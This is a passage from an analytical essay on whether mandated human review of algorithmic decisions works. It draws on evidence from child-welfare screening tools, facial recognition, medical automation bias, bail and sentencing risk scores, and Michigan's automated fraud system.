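The same invented numbers can be used to test this reply. Suppose the legislature has a 10% chance of passing the stronger rule while the mandate remains. Keeping the mandate is then worth 32.5 units, which is a 10% chance of 100 plus a 90% chance of 25. Repeal is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of the stronger rule from 10% to more than 32.5%. If the mandate is worth only 5 units, that threshold falls to 14.5%. The critics' reply is therefore strong if reviewers achieve almost nothing, but otherwise it needs evidence that mandates seriously hold up reform.

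The two legislative records provide little such evidence. The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, six years after Article 22 began to apply. Besides human oversight, the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks and achieve appropriate accuracy. While the old Article 22 was still in force, Britain developed the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which requires central government departments to publish details of tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public. According to the ICO, the register listed more than 100 systems by November 2025, including some used to detect welfare fraud. Publishing a tool's details does not show that it works, and these legislatures might have done more without Article 22, but a review mandate did not stop either of them from regulating the systems themselves.

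The EU's experience also shows that a replacement for human review can be delayed. The Digital Omnibus began as a package that would loosen Article 22 and postpone the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. The postponement is already law. If Parliament accepts the Council's approach to Article 22 before those duties start in December 2027, lenders could have more freedom to automate before the new accuracy requirements apply.

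A legislature could avoid this by letting an agency stop reviewing a particular system's decisions only after independent tests with published results.

The agency would run the system with and without reviewers on comparable cases, and could drop the reviewers only if serious errors did not increase. An agency that wanted to save on staff would then have a reason to pay for the tests. People would keep their right to contest a decision before a person, since a low error rate does not show that the decision was right for a claimant who has new evidence.

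## Do reviewers catch machine errors?

The political case for keeping a review mandate depends on reviewers doing at least some good, and reviewers are the only protection for people who never contest a decision. Measuring how often reviewers correct the machine is hard because a researcher has to know which outputs were wrong, and an agency that knew would normally have fixed them. Allegheny County accidentally produced the records needed to measure this.

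### A glitch at the child protection hotline

Call workers at Allegheny County's hotline take reports of suspected child abuse or neglect and decide which families the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which draws on the child welfare, public benefits, criminal justice and behavioral health records of everyone named in a report. One model estimates the chance that a child will be removed from home, and another estimates the chance that the child will be reported again. The tool converts these estimates into scores from 1 to 20 and displays the highest score for any child in the report. If a child scores 18 or more for removal, the tool flags the report as a "mandatory" investigation, although a worker can close it with a supervisor's approval.

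The county later discovered that the tool had been displaying wrong scores. Some database queries had returned zeros instead of a family's history, so a parent with several earlier reports could appear to have none. Most of the errors in the scores were small. The county could recalculate the scores afterwards, which allowed De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, to compare the scores workers saw with the correct ones. They excluded reports without a score, reports that the law required the county to investigate, and families with an open investigation, which left 11,802 reports, many about more than one child.

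Workers investigated reports with the same displayed score at different rates depending on whether the score was right, so they were not simply following the screen. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. Reports that deserved a flag led to an investigation about equally often whatever score the tool displayed, even when it was more than 12 points too low. The investigators' findings suggest that the workers had good reason to treat the underestimated reports differently. In the same band, the county opened a case for more than half of the underestimated families it investigated, compared with 15% of the others.

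Workers were much less successful with scores that were too high. At the top of the scale, they were clearly less likely to investigate overestimated reports, but elsewhere the difference was unclear. They investigated 66% of all flagged reports and 57% of those flagged wrongly. They therefore caught 43% of the wrong flags, but they also rejected about a third of all flags, so they were only slightly more likely to reject a flag when it was wrong.

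None of this shows that anyone noticed a fault in the tool. A worker who ignored the score and relied only on the call and the family's records would also have investigated the underestimated reports more often, because they were more serious. But the workers did not ignore the tool. Before it was introduced, they investigated 58% of the reports that would have deserved a flag, and afterwards they investigated 71%. They seem to have used the score as one piece of evidence among several. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers might have detected the glitch if the tool had displayed the inputs to its calculation, which implies that they corrected individual cases without finding the cause. Even good individual review may therefore leave a faulty tool in use.

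### What the re-analysis changed

Two years later, the same researchers returned to the data and found that the glitch had not affected reports at random (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova 2022). They compared underestimated reports with correctly displayed ones that had the same corrected score, allowing for the month, the worker and the type of allegation. The odds of an investigation were about 1.7 times as high for the underestimated reports. Among investigated reports, the odds that the family needed services or had an old case reopened were about 2.8 times as high for the underestimated ones.

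So these families were at greater risk than even the corrected score suggested, and the workers responded to that. This is good evidence of sound judgement, but the gap between 60% and 30% partly reflects how serious these particular reports were, so it does not measure only how workers respond to a wrong score.

The re-analysis was less favorable on flags, though it contained only 41 wrongly flagged reports. In a group that small, a rate of 57% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, so the difference from 66% may be due to chance. Wrongly flagged reports were more likely than similar unflagged reports to lead to an investigation, and those investigations were less likely to lead to services. Neither result met the researchers' threshold for statistical significance, but Fogliato and colleagues saw a hint of automation bias in the one situation where a worker needed permission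 to disagree with the tool.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest three reasons why workers caught the tool's errors, though their data could not test these explanations. First, workers heard the call and could look up the original records, where the family's history was still correct. Second, they had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. Third, the tool gave a number without explaining it. An explanation might have exposed the missing history, but it might also have looked so complete that workers stopped checking the records.

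The study has two main limits. It is retrospective, so the researchers could not change one feature of the job and see whether workers caught fewer errors. They also counted a score as an error only if it differed from the one the model should have displayed. The correct score was still a prediction, so it could be badly wrong about a particular child without counting as an error. The workers coped with a software fault, which is easier than knowing when to override a model that works as intended.

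### Racial gaps with and without the workers

Some errors show up only across many cases, such as a tool picking out one group too often. A team led by Hao-Fei Cheng examined this in Allegheny County in 2022 and reran its figures after the county supplied better data. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) reports that following the tool alone would have meant investigating 67.9% of Black children and 50.0% of white children, a gap of 17.9 percentage points. Workers using the tool investigated 50.2% and 43.1%, a gap of 7.1 points. The original gaps were 20 and 9 points, so the new data barely changed the size of the reduction.

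The comparison slightly overstates the workers' advantage, because the tool-only rule would have investigated 58% of all children, considerably more than the workers did. But when Fogliato and colleagues held the overall investigation rate equal, the gap was still wider for the tool alone, at 15 points compared with 9 for the workers.

A narrower gap does not prove that the decisions were better, since the level of risk may differ between groups. The evidence on accuracy is weak. In the first analysis, the tool alone was right 51.0% of the time, compared with 46.5% for workers using it. With the new data, the workers were right 50.4% of the time and the tool 48.4%. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they could no longer say which was more accurate.

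In *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) compared workers' decisions before and after the county introduced the tool. Using 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019, they estimate that the tool reduced the racial gap in investigations from about 11 points to about 8, mostly among the highest-scoring reports. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped develop the tool. All three researchers call Cheng's comparison "purely theoretical" because nobody designed the tool to work without people. That describes how the county uses the tool, but anyone deciding whether to keep a review mandate needs to consider what it would do alone. The two findings are also compatible, since workers may have reduced the disparities the tool would have produced alone, even as the tool reduced disparities in the workers' own decisions.

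### A field experiment in Colorado

*Better Together* (Grimon and Mills 2025) reports a randomized trial of a similar tool in a large Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. For randomly chosen families, they could see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would enter foster care. The trial covered 4,681 children, and the researchers used hospital records to see what happened to them afterwards.

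Children whose teams had access to the score went on to have 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, revised from 29% in an earlier abstract. The revised result is not conclusive by itself (p = 0.068), but a combined index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment also improved (p = 0.046). The teams did this without investigating more families or investigating high-scoring children more often.

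A score can help people even when they do not follow it. The teams' notes suggest that the score gave them a quick summary of the family's history, and that they then talked more about who had custody and what had recently changed. The model did not use the current allegation, so a child with no history could get a low score even if the caller clearly described sexual abuse, and a child from a family with a long history could get a high score even if the caller described nothing that legally counted as abuse. These are broken-leg cases, and the workers always had information that the model lacked because the county had deliberately limited the tool's data.

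The trial's best evidence about catching errors comes from children who had the highest possible score but whom teams chose not to investigate. When teams didn't have the tool, the harm these children later suffered was nearly 0.6 standard deviations above the mean, compared with about 0.1 when teams had it. So when teams knew about a top score and disregarded it, the child was usually not in unusual danger, although the difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.070).

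Still, Grimon and Mills tested the effect of giving people a tool, while a review mandate is supposed to add people to one. The law barred them from letting the tool decide alone, so they simulated this using assumptions that favored the tool. Teams with the tool did better than the simulated tool, but the difference could have been due to chance. Their abstract overstates this result by saying that the combination would outperform automation.

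Reviewers can also catch errors simply because they give the scores little weight. For *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (2026), Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues read transcripts of meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, that covered 207 reports, some of which had scores. The workers took little notice of middling scores. When a score disagreed with their own view, they tended to explain it away, saying that the algorithm gave too much weight to old records or did not know the context. The researchers found only two cases in which a high score changed a decision.

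These workers are clearly not rubber-stamping the scores. But a team that discounts every score it disagrees with will catch nearly all the machine errors it can recognize, and will also discount accurate scores when it disagrees with them.

### Where reviewers let errors through

The London police provide the usual counterexample. Fussey and Murray (2019), in their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology*, studied a system that compared passing faces with a watchlist and alerted officers to possible matches. Davies (2019) reported for ABC News that the researchers had access to six of ten trials between June 2018 and February 2019. The system produced 42 matches, and the researchers could confirm only eight as correct. The Enfield Independent, a local newspaper, reported that officers rejected 16.

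The officers therefore let 26 matches through, about three times as many as proved correct, which is the basis of Green's comparison. Critics seldom mention that, if all 34 unconfirmed matches were wrong, the officers caught 16 of them, or 47%. Stopping everyone the system picked out would have meant 34 mistaken stops, and the officers' checks reduced that to at most 18. This is a real benefit, although the remaining mistaken matches still outnumbered the correct ones.

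These figures are old, and the police now use the technology much more widely. In a six-month pilot in Croydon, over 470,000 people passed the cameras and police made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). Campaigners who want the expansion halted point to a man whom police wrongly arrested after a match. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that rail police scanned more than 500,000 faces and got one false match and no arrests. If false matches are now that rare, mistaken stops should be rarer too, whatever the officers do. But one false match gives almost no evidence of how well officers check matches, so the later trials neither confirm nor overturn the 2019 finding about officers.

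Some officials who handle benefits and job support have rarely used their power to overrule an algorithm. From 2014, Polish job centers used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could get. Staff could change a profile, but Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz (2015), in *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland*, reported that they did so in fewer than one case in 100.

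As with credit scores, the fact that staff frequently agreed with the tool does not by itself prove that they were rubber-stamping. But they could have caught most of its errors only if more than 98% of the profiles were right, which is unlikely for a tool that sorts people into three groups using a questionnaire. Poland abandoned the profiling in 2019, so the figure can't show how Polish officials would treat a newer system.

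Medical experiments can measure more directly how often reviewers catch errors, because the researchers decide in advance which suggestions will be wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms using suggestions supposedly from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct grade about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced gave the correct grade 20% of the time, the middle group 25% and the most experienced 46%.

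Another much-cited figure comes from a 2023 trial by Wang and colleagues, in which 40 clinicians looked for a torn knee ligament on scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) uses the trial as evidence that the oversight required by the AI Act can fail. But the figure is a share of the errors the clinicians still made with AI assistance, not the share of the machine's errors that they missed. The same percentage could come from a trial in which the AI helped a great deal and the clinicians made very few errors.

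More recent work suggests that language models cause the same problem. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan, all already trained to use AI, six written cases and advice from a chatbot. Half of the doctors got deliberately wrong advice in three of the cases. They scored about 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the doctors whose advice contained no planted errors.

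Planted errors make trials like these possible, but they also make them artificial. Half of the cases in the Pakistani trial came with bad advice, and a real product that was wrong that often would soon make a doctor suspicious. Errors in a good system are much rarer, so a reviewer has less reason to look for them. But a doctor may check more carefully when a mistake would hurt her own patient. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

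In the most famous case of a person catching a machine error, Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty on 26 September 1983 when early-warning satellites reported that the United States had launched five missiles. He told his superiors that it was a false alarm, partly because a real attack would have involved many more missiles and ground radar had detected nothing. He was right, and the case shows how much a single catch can matter. It doesn't show how often reviewers catch errors, since we don't know how many other officers would have passed on the warning, and people remember the episode because he was right.

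### What separates catches from misses

The hotline workers had evidence that the tool had not used or had misread, and Petrov had radar data to check against the warning. The radiologists were looking at the same image that the AI had supposedly read, so they could catch an error only by being better at reading it. The London officers had the same two pictures to compare as the system did, and could learn more only by stopping the person, which was the harm they were supposed to prevent. These cases fit the broken-leg argument, which holds that a person can improve on a formula's prediction when they have relevant evidence that the formula did not use.

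Practice at deciding without the machine also seems to matter. The most experienced radiologists caught more than twice as many errors as the least experienced, and the hotline workers had done their job before the tool was introduced. De-Arteaga and colleagues asked whether people hired after the tool's introduction would do as well, but their data end in December 2017, only 17 months after the tool came into use. If catching errors depends on skills that people learned without the machine, an agency's early results could make its review look safer than it will be ten years later.

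Whether reviewers catch errors may also depend on how hard it is to disagree with the tool. Hotline workers could investigate a low-scoring family without asking anyone, and that is where they caught most errors. They needed a supervisor's approval to close a flagged report, and may have deferred to the tool in those cases. The county has this rule because it worries more about missing an abused child than about making an unnecessary visit. As a result, scores that are too low get more scrutiny than scores that are too high, which harms families who are investigated needlessly.

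The form of the output may also affect whether reviewers catch errors. A worker who sees a score of 13 still has to decide what to do, while a radiologist who sees a suggested grade for a mammogram already has an answer and only needs to accept it. Many automated decisions about benefits or credit also reach the reviewer as an answer, in the form of a refusal that is ready to send.

These settings differ in too many ways for a comparison to show which condition matters most. Independent evidence is the most plausible candidate, and also the easiest for an outsider to check. A court or regulator need only ask what the official knew about the case that was not in the machine's input.

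## Do overrides improve on a working model?

Whether a reviewer's overrides reduce errors depends partly on how often the model is wrong. Suppose she checks 1,000 decisions, reversing 60% of the wrong ones and 5% of the correct ones, and both kinds of error do equal harm. If the model is wrong in 5% of cases, she corrects 30 of its 50 errors but wrongly reverses 47.5 of its 950 correct decisions, so total errors rise from 50 to 67.5. If the model is wrong in 85% of cases, as it was when Michigan used computers to determine benefit fraud without human review, she corrects 510 errors and wrongly reverses 7.5 correct decisions, so total errors fall from 850 to 347.5.

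| Model's error rate | Errors corrected | Correct decisions spoiled | False-reversal rate at which review breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30 | 47.5 | 3.2% |
| 10% | 60 | 45 | 6.7% |
| 20% | 120 | 40 | 15% |
| 85% | 510 | 7.5 | None: she always helps |

Call the model's error rate *e*, the catch rate *c* and the false-reversal rate *f*. Out of all decisions, the reviewer corrects a share of *c* × *e* and spoils a share of *f* × (1 − *e*). She therefore reduces the number of errors only if

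*f* < *c* × *e* ÷ (1 − *e*).

At an error rate of 5%, the limit is 0.6 × 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or about 3.2%. At an error rate of 85%, the limit is above 100%, so she would help even if she reversed every correct decision. Overrides reduce errors if more than half of them are right. At the 5% error rate, only 30 of 77.5 overrides, or 39%, are right.

If the two kinds of error do unequal harm, the limit moves in opposite directions for lenient and harsh overrides. Suppose that 5% of a bail model's recommendations to jail and 5% of its recommendations to release are wrong, and that jailing someone needlessly does twice as much harm as releasing someone who then offends. The limit doubles to 6.3% when the reviewer releases people the model recommended jailing, and halves to 1.6% when she jails people it recommended releasing. A reviewer with a false-reversal rate of 5% would therefore reduce harm overall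 with her lenient overrides but increase it with her harsh ones.

### The outcomes nobody sees

American bail courts have provided the best evidence on real overrides, because many of them use risk scores and leave the decision to a judge. But when a judge jails a man whose score favored release, nobody learns whether he would have come back to court. Researchers can therefore check the outcomes of lenient overrides but not of most harsh ones.

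Researchers call this the selective labels problem. One simple solution is to assume that people in jail would have behaved like released people with the same score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judging, point out that this ignores anything the judge knew and the algorithm did not. Such a test would be particularly unfair to defenders of review, who argue that judges sometimes have relevant information the algorithm lacks.

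The review describes another difficulty, the "omitted payoff" problem. A judge's decision does not reveal her prediction, because she may have had other reasons for it. A judge who sends a low-risk burglar to prison may agree that he is low-risk and still think he deserves prison. Bail is easier to study than sentencing in this respect, because the law in some places limits bail judges to considering whether the defendant will flee or offend.

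### Sixty-two bail judges

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. For each case, the judge received a report with a recommendation to release or detain the defendant and scores from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court and the risk of a new arrest. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

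The three economists compared the rate of misconduct among the people each judge released with the rate the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants. Misconduct means missing a court date or being arrested again. Holding the release rate equal separates skill from leniency. A judge who wants to release more people than the algorithm does, but ranks them in the same order, will have exactly the same misconduct rate as the algorithm.

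To calculate the algorithm's rate, the economists had to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. The court assigned cases to judges almost at random within each shift, so the judges saw similar defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone with a score below a given level, so few outcomes were missing for those defendants. The economists plotted the judges' release rates against their misconduct rates and extended the line to the point where a judge would release everyone. They repeated this for a range of scores. The method assumes that the line continues in roughly the same direction, but it allows for judges having information that the algorithm lacked.

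They estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better, with a standard error of about six percentage points. About 69% did worse than they would have by choosing at random, though that figure is much less certain, with a standard error of 14 points. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 points, or 15%.

Money bail may partly explain how experienced judges could do worse than chance. The study counts a defendant as detained if the judge set bail and he could not pay it, so a judge who misjudged what people could afford would in effect jail them for being poor rather than dangerous. The less skilled judges set money bail about ten percentage points more often than the others for defendants with the same score, and did particularly badly when they used it.

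The judges also had little chance to learn anything new. They generally decided from the written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes, and they seldom asked the defendant a question. The report did contain facts that the score ignored, such as homelessness or a court officer's warning about a threat to a victim. This hurried review on paper cannot show how the same judges would have done after a proper hearing, but it is a fair test of what many review mandates are likely to produce.

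The results also cast doubt on courts' assumption that judges can tell how much weight to give risk scores. Green recounts that in *Malenchik v. State of Indiana* (2010), the Indiana Supreme Court allowed the scores in sentencing and deferred to the "sound discernment and discretion of trial judges" on their weight. Most judges in the mid-Atlantic study did not exercise their discretion with such discernment, at least in predicting misconduct.

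The 90% figure changed little when Angelova and colleagues varied their method. It fell to 87% when they relied less on extrapolation, and rose to 95% when they replaced the city's simple points system with a machine-learning model. But this doesn't show that the figure holds for human judgement in general. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that Ashesh Rambachan, using different bail data, estimated that at least 20% of judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. The two estimates may be compatible, since his is a minimum and comes from a different test, but a defender of human review can reasonably ask for the 90% result to be replicated in other cities.

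### A randomized trial in Wisconsin

In the first randomized field trial of a risk score in court, the judge did better than the score. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner, Imai and colleagues, 2025) reports interim results from Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides at a first hearing whether to demand cash bail. The judge received the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used risk score, in a random half of 1,891 cases. The researchers counted bail as an error if the person would not have committed a new crime if released without it, and release without bail as an error if the person then committed one.

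Random assignment let the researchers avoid most of the problem of missing outcomes. The two groups of cases should contain about the same share of people who would stay out of trouble, so if the judge released more of these people when the score was available, they must have demanded bail from fewer of them. The researchers could therefore calculate the difference in errors between the groups without knowing the total in either.

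The study found no significant difference. Without seeing the tool's recommendation, the judge departed from it in slightly more than 30% of cases, and seeing it increased agreement by only 5.6 percentage points. Seeing the score also did not noticeably improve the judge's choice of when to depart from the recommendation.

The tool never decided a case alone in the trial, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate upper and lower bounds on its performance. It would clearly have demanded unnecessary bail more often than the judge did, but there was no clear difference in how many future offenders each released. The researchers conclude that the judge is preferable to the tool if needless bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who offends. Below that ratio, the data do not show which is better. The sample is only about 40% of the cases in the full trial, so the final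 results could differ.

This finding and the mid-Atlantic one can both be true, because the two studies measure different things. Angelova and colleagues compare judge and algorithm at the same release rate, so their result depends only on which ranks defendants better by risk. The Wisconsin comparison also depends on the risk threshold at which each chooses bail over release. A tool could rank people better than the judge and still recommend bail for too many of them. If that happened in Dane County, the county could fix much of the problem by raising the tool's threshold. The trial shows that a judge can protect people from a tool with a badly set threshold, which is useful until the threshold is fixed.

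### Other tasks and other studies

The largest synthesis outside the courts, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured how well people, an AI system and the two together did the same task. On average, the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. This loss appeared in tasks that involved making decisions, while combinations did better on tasks that involved creating content, such as writing. The combination outperformed both people and the AI when people were the better of the two, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

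The experiments found that when an algorithm outperforms people, their involvement makes the results worse on average, and this applies to an agency whose algorithm outperforms its staff. The Colorado child welfare trial may be an exception, although Grimon and Mills could only simulate what the tool would have done alone. The experiments also date from 2020 to mid-2023, and people's experience with AI has changed a great deal since. When participants in an experiment see only what the AI sees, they cannot notice relevant facts that the AI lacks, so the pooled result is weaker evidence about reviewers who can make their own inquiries.

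Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review newer work, but only in criminal justice and without a systematic search. They conclude that risk tools have had at most modest effects on judges' decisions. They see no sign that judges rely on the tools too much, and note that judges in Virginia paid less attention to their tool over time. So these judges were not rubber-stamping, but like the Douglas County social workers, they may have discounted good advice along with bad.

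### Aims that the score leaves out

Defenders can object that these studies evaluate judges on a single goal. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) gives several reasons to let judges depart from an algorithm. The judge may have morally relevant information that the algorithm lacks, the data may contain mistakes, or people may regard a human decision as more legitimate. An override for the first or third reason could be right even if it leads to more crime.

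Virginia provides the best evidence for this reply. In July 2002 its courts began using a risk score statewide that recommended probation or a shorter jail term for the least risky quarter of certain nonviolent offenders. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac 2019) compared eligible offenders with ineligible ones before and after the change, using felony sentences from fiscal years 2000 to 2004. The recommendations did affect sentences. Offenders who just qualified for leniency were six percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those who just missed it. But courts followed only 44% of the recommendations for leniency.

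Stevenson and Doleac counted new felony convictions within three years of sentencing for everyone, so an offender who spent that time in prison counted as not reoffending. This measures the effect of the whole policy, including any crime that prison prevented, without estimating what prisoners would have done if free. They found no overall change in imprisonment of nonviolent offenders and no decline in reoffending. If anything, reoffending rose by about one percentage point.

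Youth was a large part of the explanation. The tool gave offenders 13 extra points for being under 30, more than the nine it gave for having been in jail or prison five or more times as an adult. Judges have long been more lenient with young people because they consider them less to blame, and they continued to be. The tool still raised the chance of incarceration for defendants under 23 by four percentage points relative to older ones, but the increase would have been 15 percentage points if courts had followed every recommendation. In the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) add that following the tool strictly would have reduced incarceration overall while lengthening young people's sentences.

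A judge who spares a 19-year-old because he is immature is being lenient, not misjudging risk. Stevenson and Doleac think earlier research exaggerated judges' errors by overlooking this. One well-known simulation, for example, found that an algorithm could cut pretrial crime by up to 24% without jailing more people. But leniency toward the young is a general policy, and a legislature that agreed with it could remove age from the score instead of relying on judges' overrides.

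The reply is weaker against the mid-Atlantic study, because the law there allowed judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. A judge might still have cared more about violence than about missed court dates, so Angelova and colleagues repeated their analysis with each type of misconduct weighted by its cost to society. They found that 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm. When they split defendants by race, age, education level and charge, at least 74% of judges did worse in every group. These checks would still understate the skill of a judge who quietly released parents so that they could look after their children.

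Judges also probably don't usually weigh many subtle considerations. The psychologist Mandeep Dhami and a colleague studied British bail decisions and found that very simple rules could predict them. In one experiment that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, a rule with only two factors best described how about three-quarters of the participants decided. A judge may sincerely believe that she considers the whole person but in practice follow a cruder formula than the algorithm's.

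Some of the aims that a score omits are bad. In the Virginia courts that responded most to the tool, racial disparities in sentencing grew, partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges were more lenient to white defendants than to Black defendants with the same high score. Stevenson and Doleac found no such increase statewide, though they could not rule out a moderate one.

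Kentucky's bail judges showed a similar pattern. From June 2011, the state recommended that judges not demand money bail from defendants below a certain risk score. The economist Alex Albright compared cases on either side of that score before and after the change, and found that the recommendation increased lenient bail by 30% to 40% in borderline cases, even though the risk predictions had not changed. But Albright reports in a presentation of the study that judges overrode the recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same score. The study compares bail decisions, which the court records for every defendant, so the missing outcomes don't affect this finding. Because it doesn't compare outcomes, it can't show which overrides were mistaken.

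*Ghosting the Machine* (2023), a study of judges' resistance to risk tools, summarizes earlier research as showing that such overrides widened Kentucky's racial gap and cancelled out any overall increase in releases. Stevenson and Doleac attribute most of the growth in racial disparities in early bail studies to regional differences in how much courts used the tools, so uneven treatment by individual judges may not be the main reason the gap widened. A Black defendant could instead lose out because his county's judges ignored the recommendation for everyone.

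Judges also have their careers to think about. Albright explains the Kentucky result by arguing that a lenient recommendation shields a judge from blame if the person she releases commits a crime. Elections can make judges harsher instead. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote and soon returned to normal, with little change in misconduct. A defender who values discretion because it allows mercy has to accept that a judge worried about her career can use it to protect herself.

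Kentucky also tried taking the bail decision away from judges in minor cases, with a program that automatically released people without bail if they were arrested for low-level offenses. Albright (2025), in *No Money Bail, No Problems?*, found that the program cut the total hours arrestees spent in detention by 43%. Missed court appearances rose by 3.3 percentage points, and rearrests by a statistically insignificant 0.7 points. Because the program released people whom judges might have held, it revealed some outcomes that are normally missing from the data. Whether the tradeoff was worthwhile depends on how much jail time one would accept to prevent a missed hearing, but in these cases judges' individual decisions had added rather little safety.

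### Finding the good judges in advance

The 10% of judges who beat the algorithm show that some people use discretion well. A review mandate could use that discretion if agencies knew whom to trust with an override.

Angelova and colleagues found no significant link between judges' skill at overriding the algorithm and their years of experience, sex, race, political party, law degree or past work as a prosecutor. The better judges did not override less often than the others. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be among the better judges, but the study covered only 62 judges, so that result could easily change.

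Past results are more useful. The economists split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half and found that performance in the two halves had a correlation of 0.64 after they allowed for statistical noise, so the differences between judges are not just luck. But they warn that their estimates are generally too imprecise to show how well any particular judge performs. They also define "high-skill" judges generously, as all those whose probability of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90%.

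It is hard to show that an individual judge does better than the algorithm. The better group's misconduct rate was about 1.5 percentage points lower than the algorithm's. An average judge in the study released around 500 defendants in three and a half years, and with so few cases, chance alone would typically move her misconduct rate by about 1.6 points. By a rough estimate, she would need about 2,300 released defendants, or some 15 years of work, to show with the usual confidence that she was 1.5 points better. The other group did worse than the algorithm by 3.5 points on average, which is easier to detect, so a court could find out that a judge should stop overriding long before it could confirm that another should continue.

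Most agencies could not do even that calculation, because it requires cases that reach reviewers more or less at random and a recorded outcome. A welfare office that wrongly refuses a claim may never learn of the mistake, and a newly hired caseworker has no track record.

An agency might instead teach everyone to do what the better judges do. The better and less skilled judges used the information in the algorithm in almost the same way but differed in how they used everything else. The less skilled judges were more likely to detain people who had an out-of-state address or no telephone number, neither of which is a good predictor of misconduct, and more likely to release people whom court officers had flagged as a threat. They also overreacted after hearing a case in which a defendant on release had been arrested for a serious violent offense, releasing 5.6 percentage points fewer of the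 unrelated defendants who came next, while the better judges hardly changed. Among the 28 judges who answered a survey, the better ones put more weight on mental health, drug problems and money, and less on race.

The better judges ordered supervision, and treatment for drug and alcohol problems, more often than the others. If these measures improved defendants' behavior, some of the judges' advantage came from that rather than from better prediction. This would support the case for human review, since a risk score cannot arrange treatment. Ordering such measures would also be easier to teach than intuition, and a court could order them for everyone the algorithm releases.

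Angelova and colleagues suggest training judges to focus on the relevant facts and giving them regular feedback about the people they released. They also suggest giving the algorithm the facts that skilled judges use, which would gradually make those judges' overrides less necessary.

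## What happened to decisions when the reviewer was removed: Michigan and Australia

Welfare agencies in Michigan and Australia took people out of decisions about benefits, and later inquiries examined the results. Researchers who study bail, by contrast, mostly have to estimate what an algorithm would do without a judge. Each welfare agency built a system that let it accuse people of owing money before any official had looked at their case. Neither case began with a legislature repealing a review mandate, the change the British taskforce had wanted.

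### Fraud findings by computer in Michigan

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to process claims and look for fraud. The agency was short of money after the recession. According to Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, the state's auditor had also found that it might have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments and had failed to collect fraud penalties for more than three years. MiDAS decided many fraud cases by itself and referred others to an investigator.

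Michigan laid off many of its staff as the MiDAS computer system took over their work, Kohl writes in *Automated Stategraft*. MiDAS examined claims dating back to 2007, and the agency sent notices to addresses that people had since left. Anyone who did not appeal within 30 days lost the right to a hearing on the facts, even if the notice never arrived. A person found to have committed fraud had to repay the benefits plus a penalty of four times that amount, so someone wrongly found to have taken $10,000 owed $50,000 before interest.

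The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped letting the computer decide fraud cases alone in August 2015 and later rechecked its findings. The agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final count for 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. The computer had made 40,195 of them alone, and the agency reversed 85% of those, or roughly 34,200. The computer had referred the other 22,589 to an investigator, and the agency reversed 44% of those, or roughly 9,900.

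People more often quote 93%, a figure from an earlier batch of 22,427 cases. Michigan Public's *State review* reported at the time that the state had reviewed only some of its cases. Kohl nevertheless applies the 93% to more than 60,000 findings, and Carr gives it as the error rate of the whole system. If that batch was part of the later 40,195, the agency must have reversed only about three-quarters of the remaining computer-only findings.

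### How much of the gap the investigators explain

Cases were not assigned to investigators at random, so the gap between 85% and 44% may not be entirely due to their work. The figures also leave out accusations that investigators dismissed, because the agency counted only cases in which a fraud finding survived the investigation.

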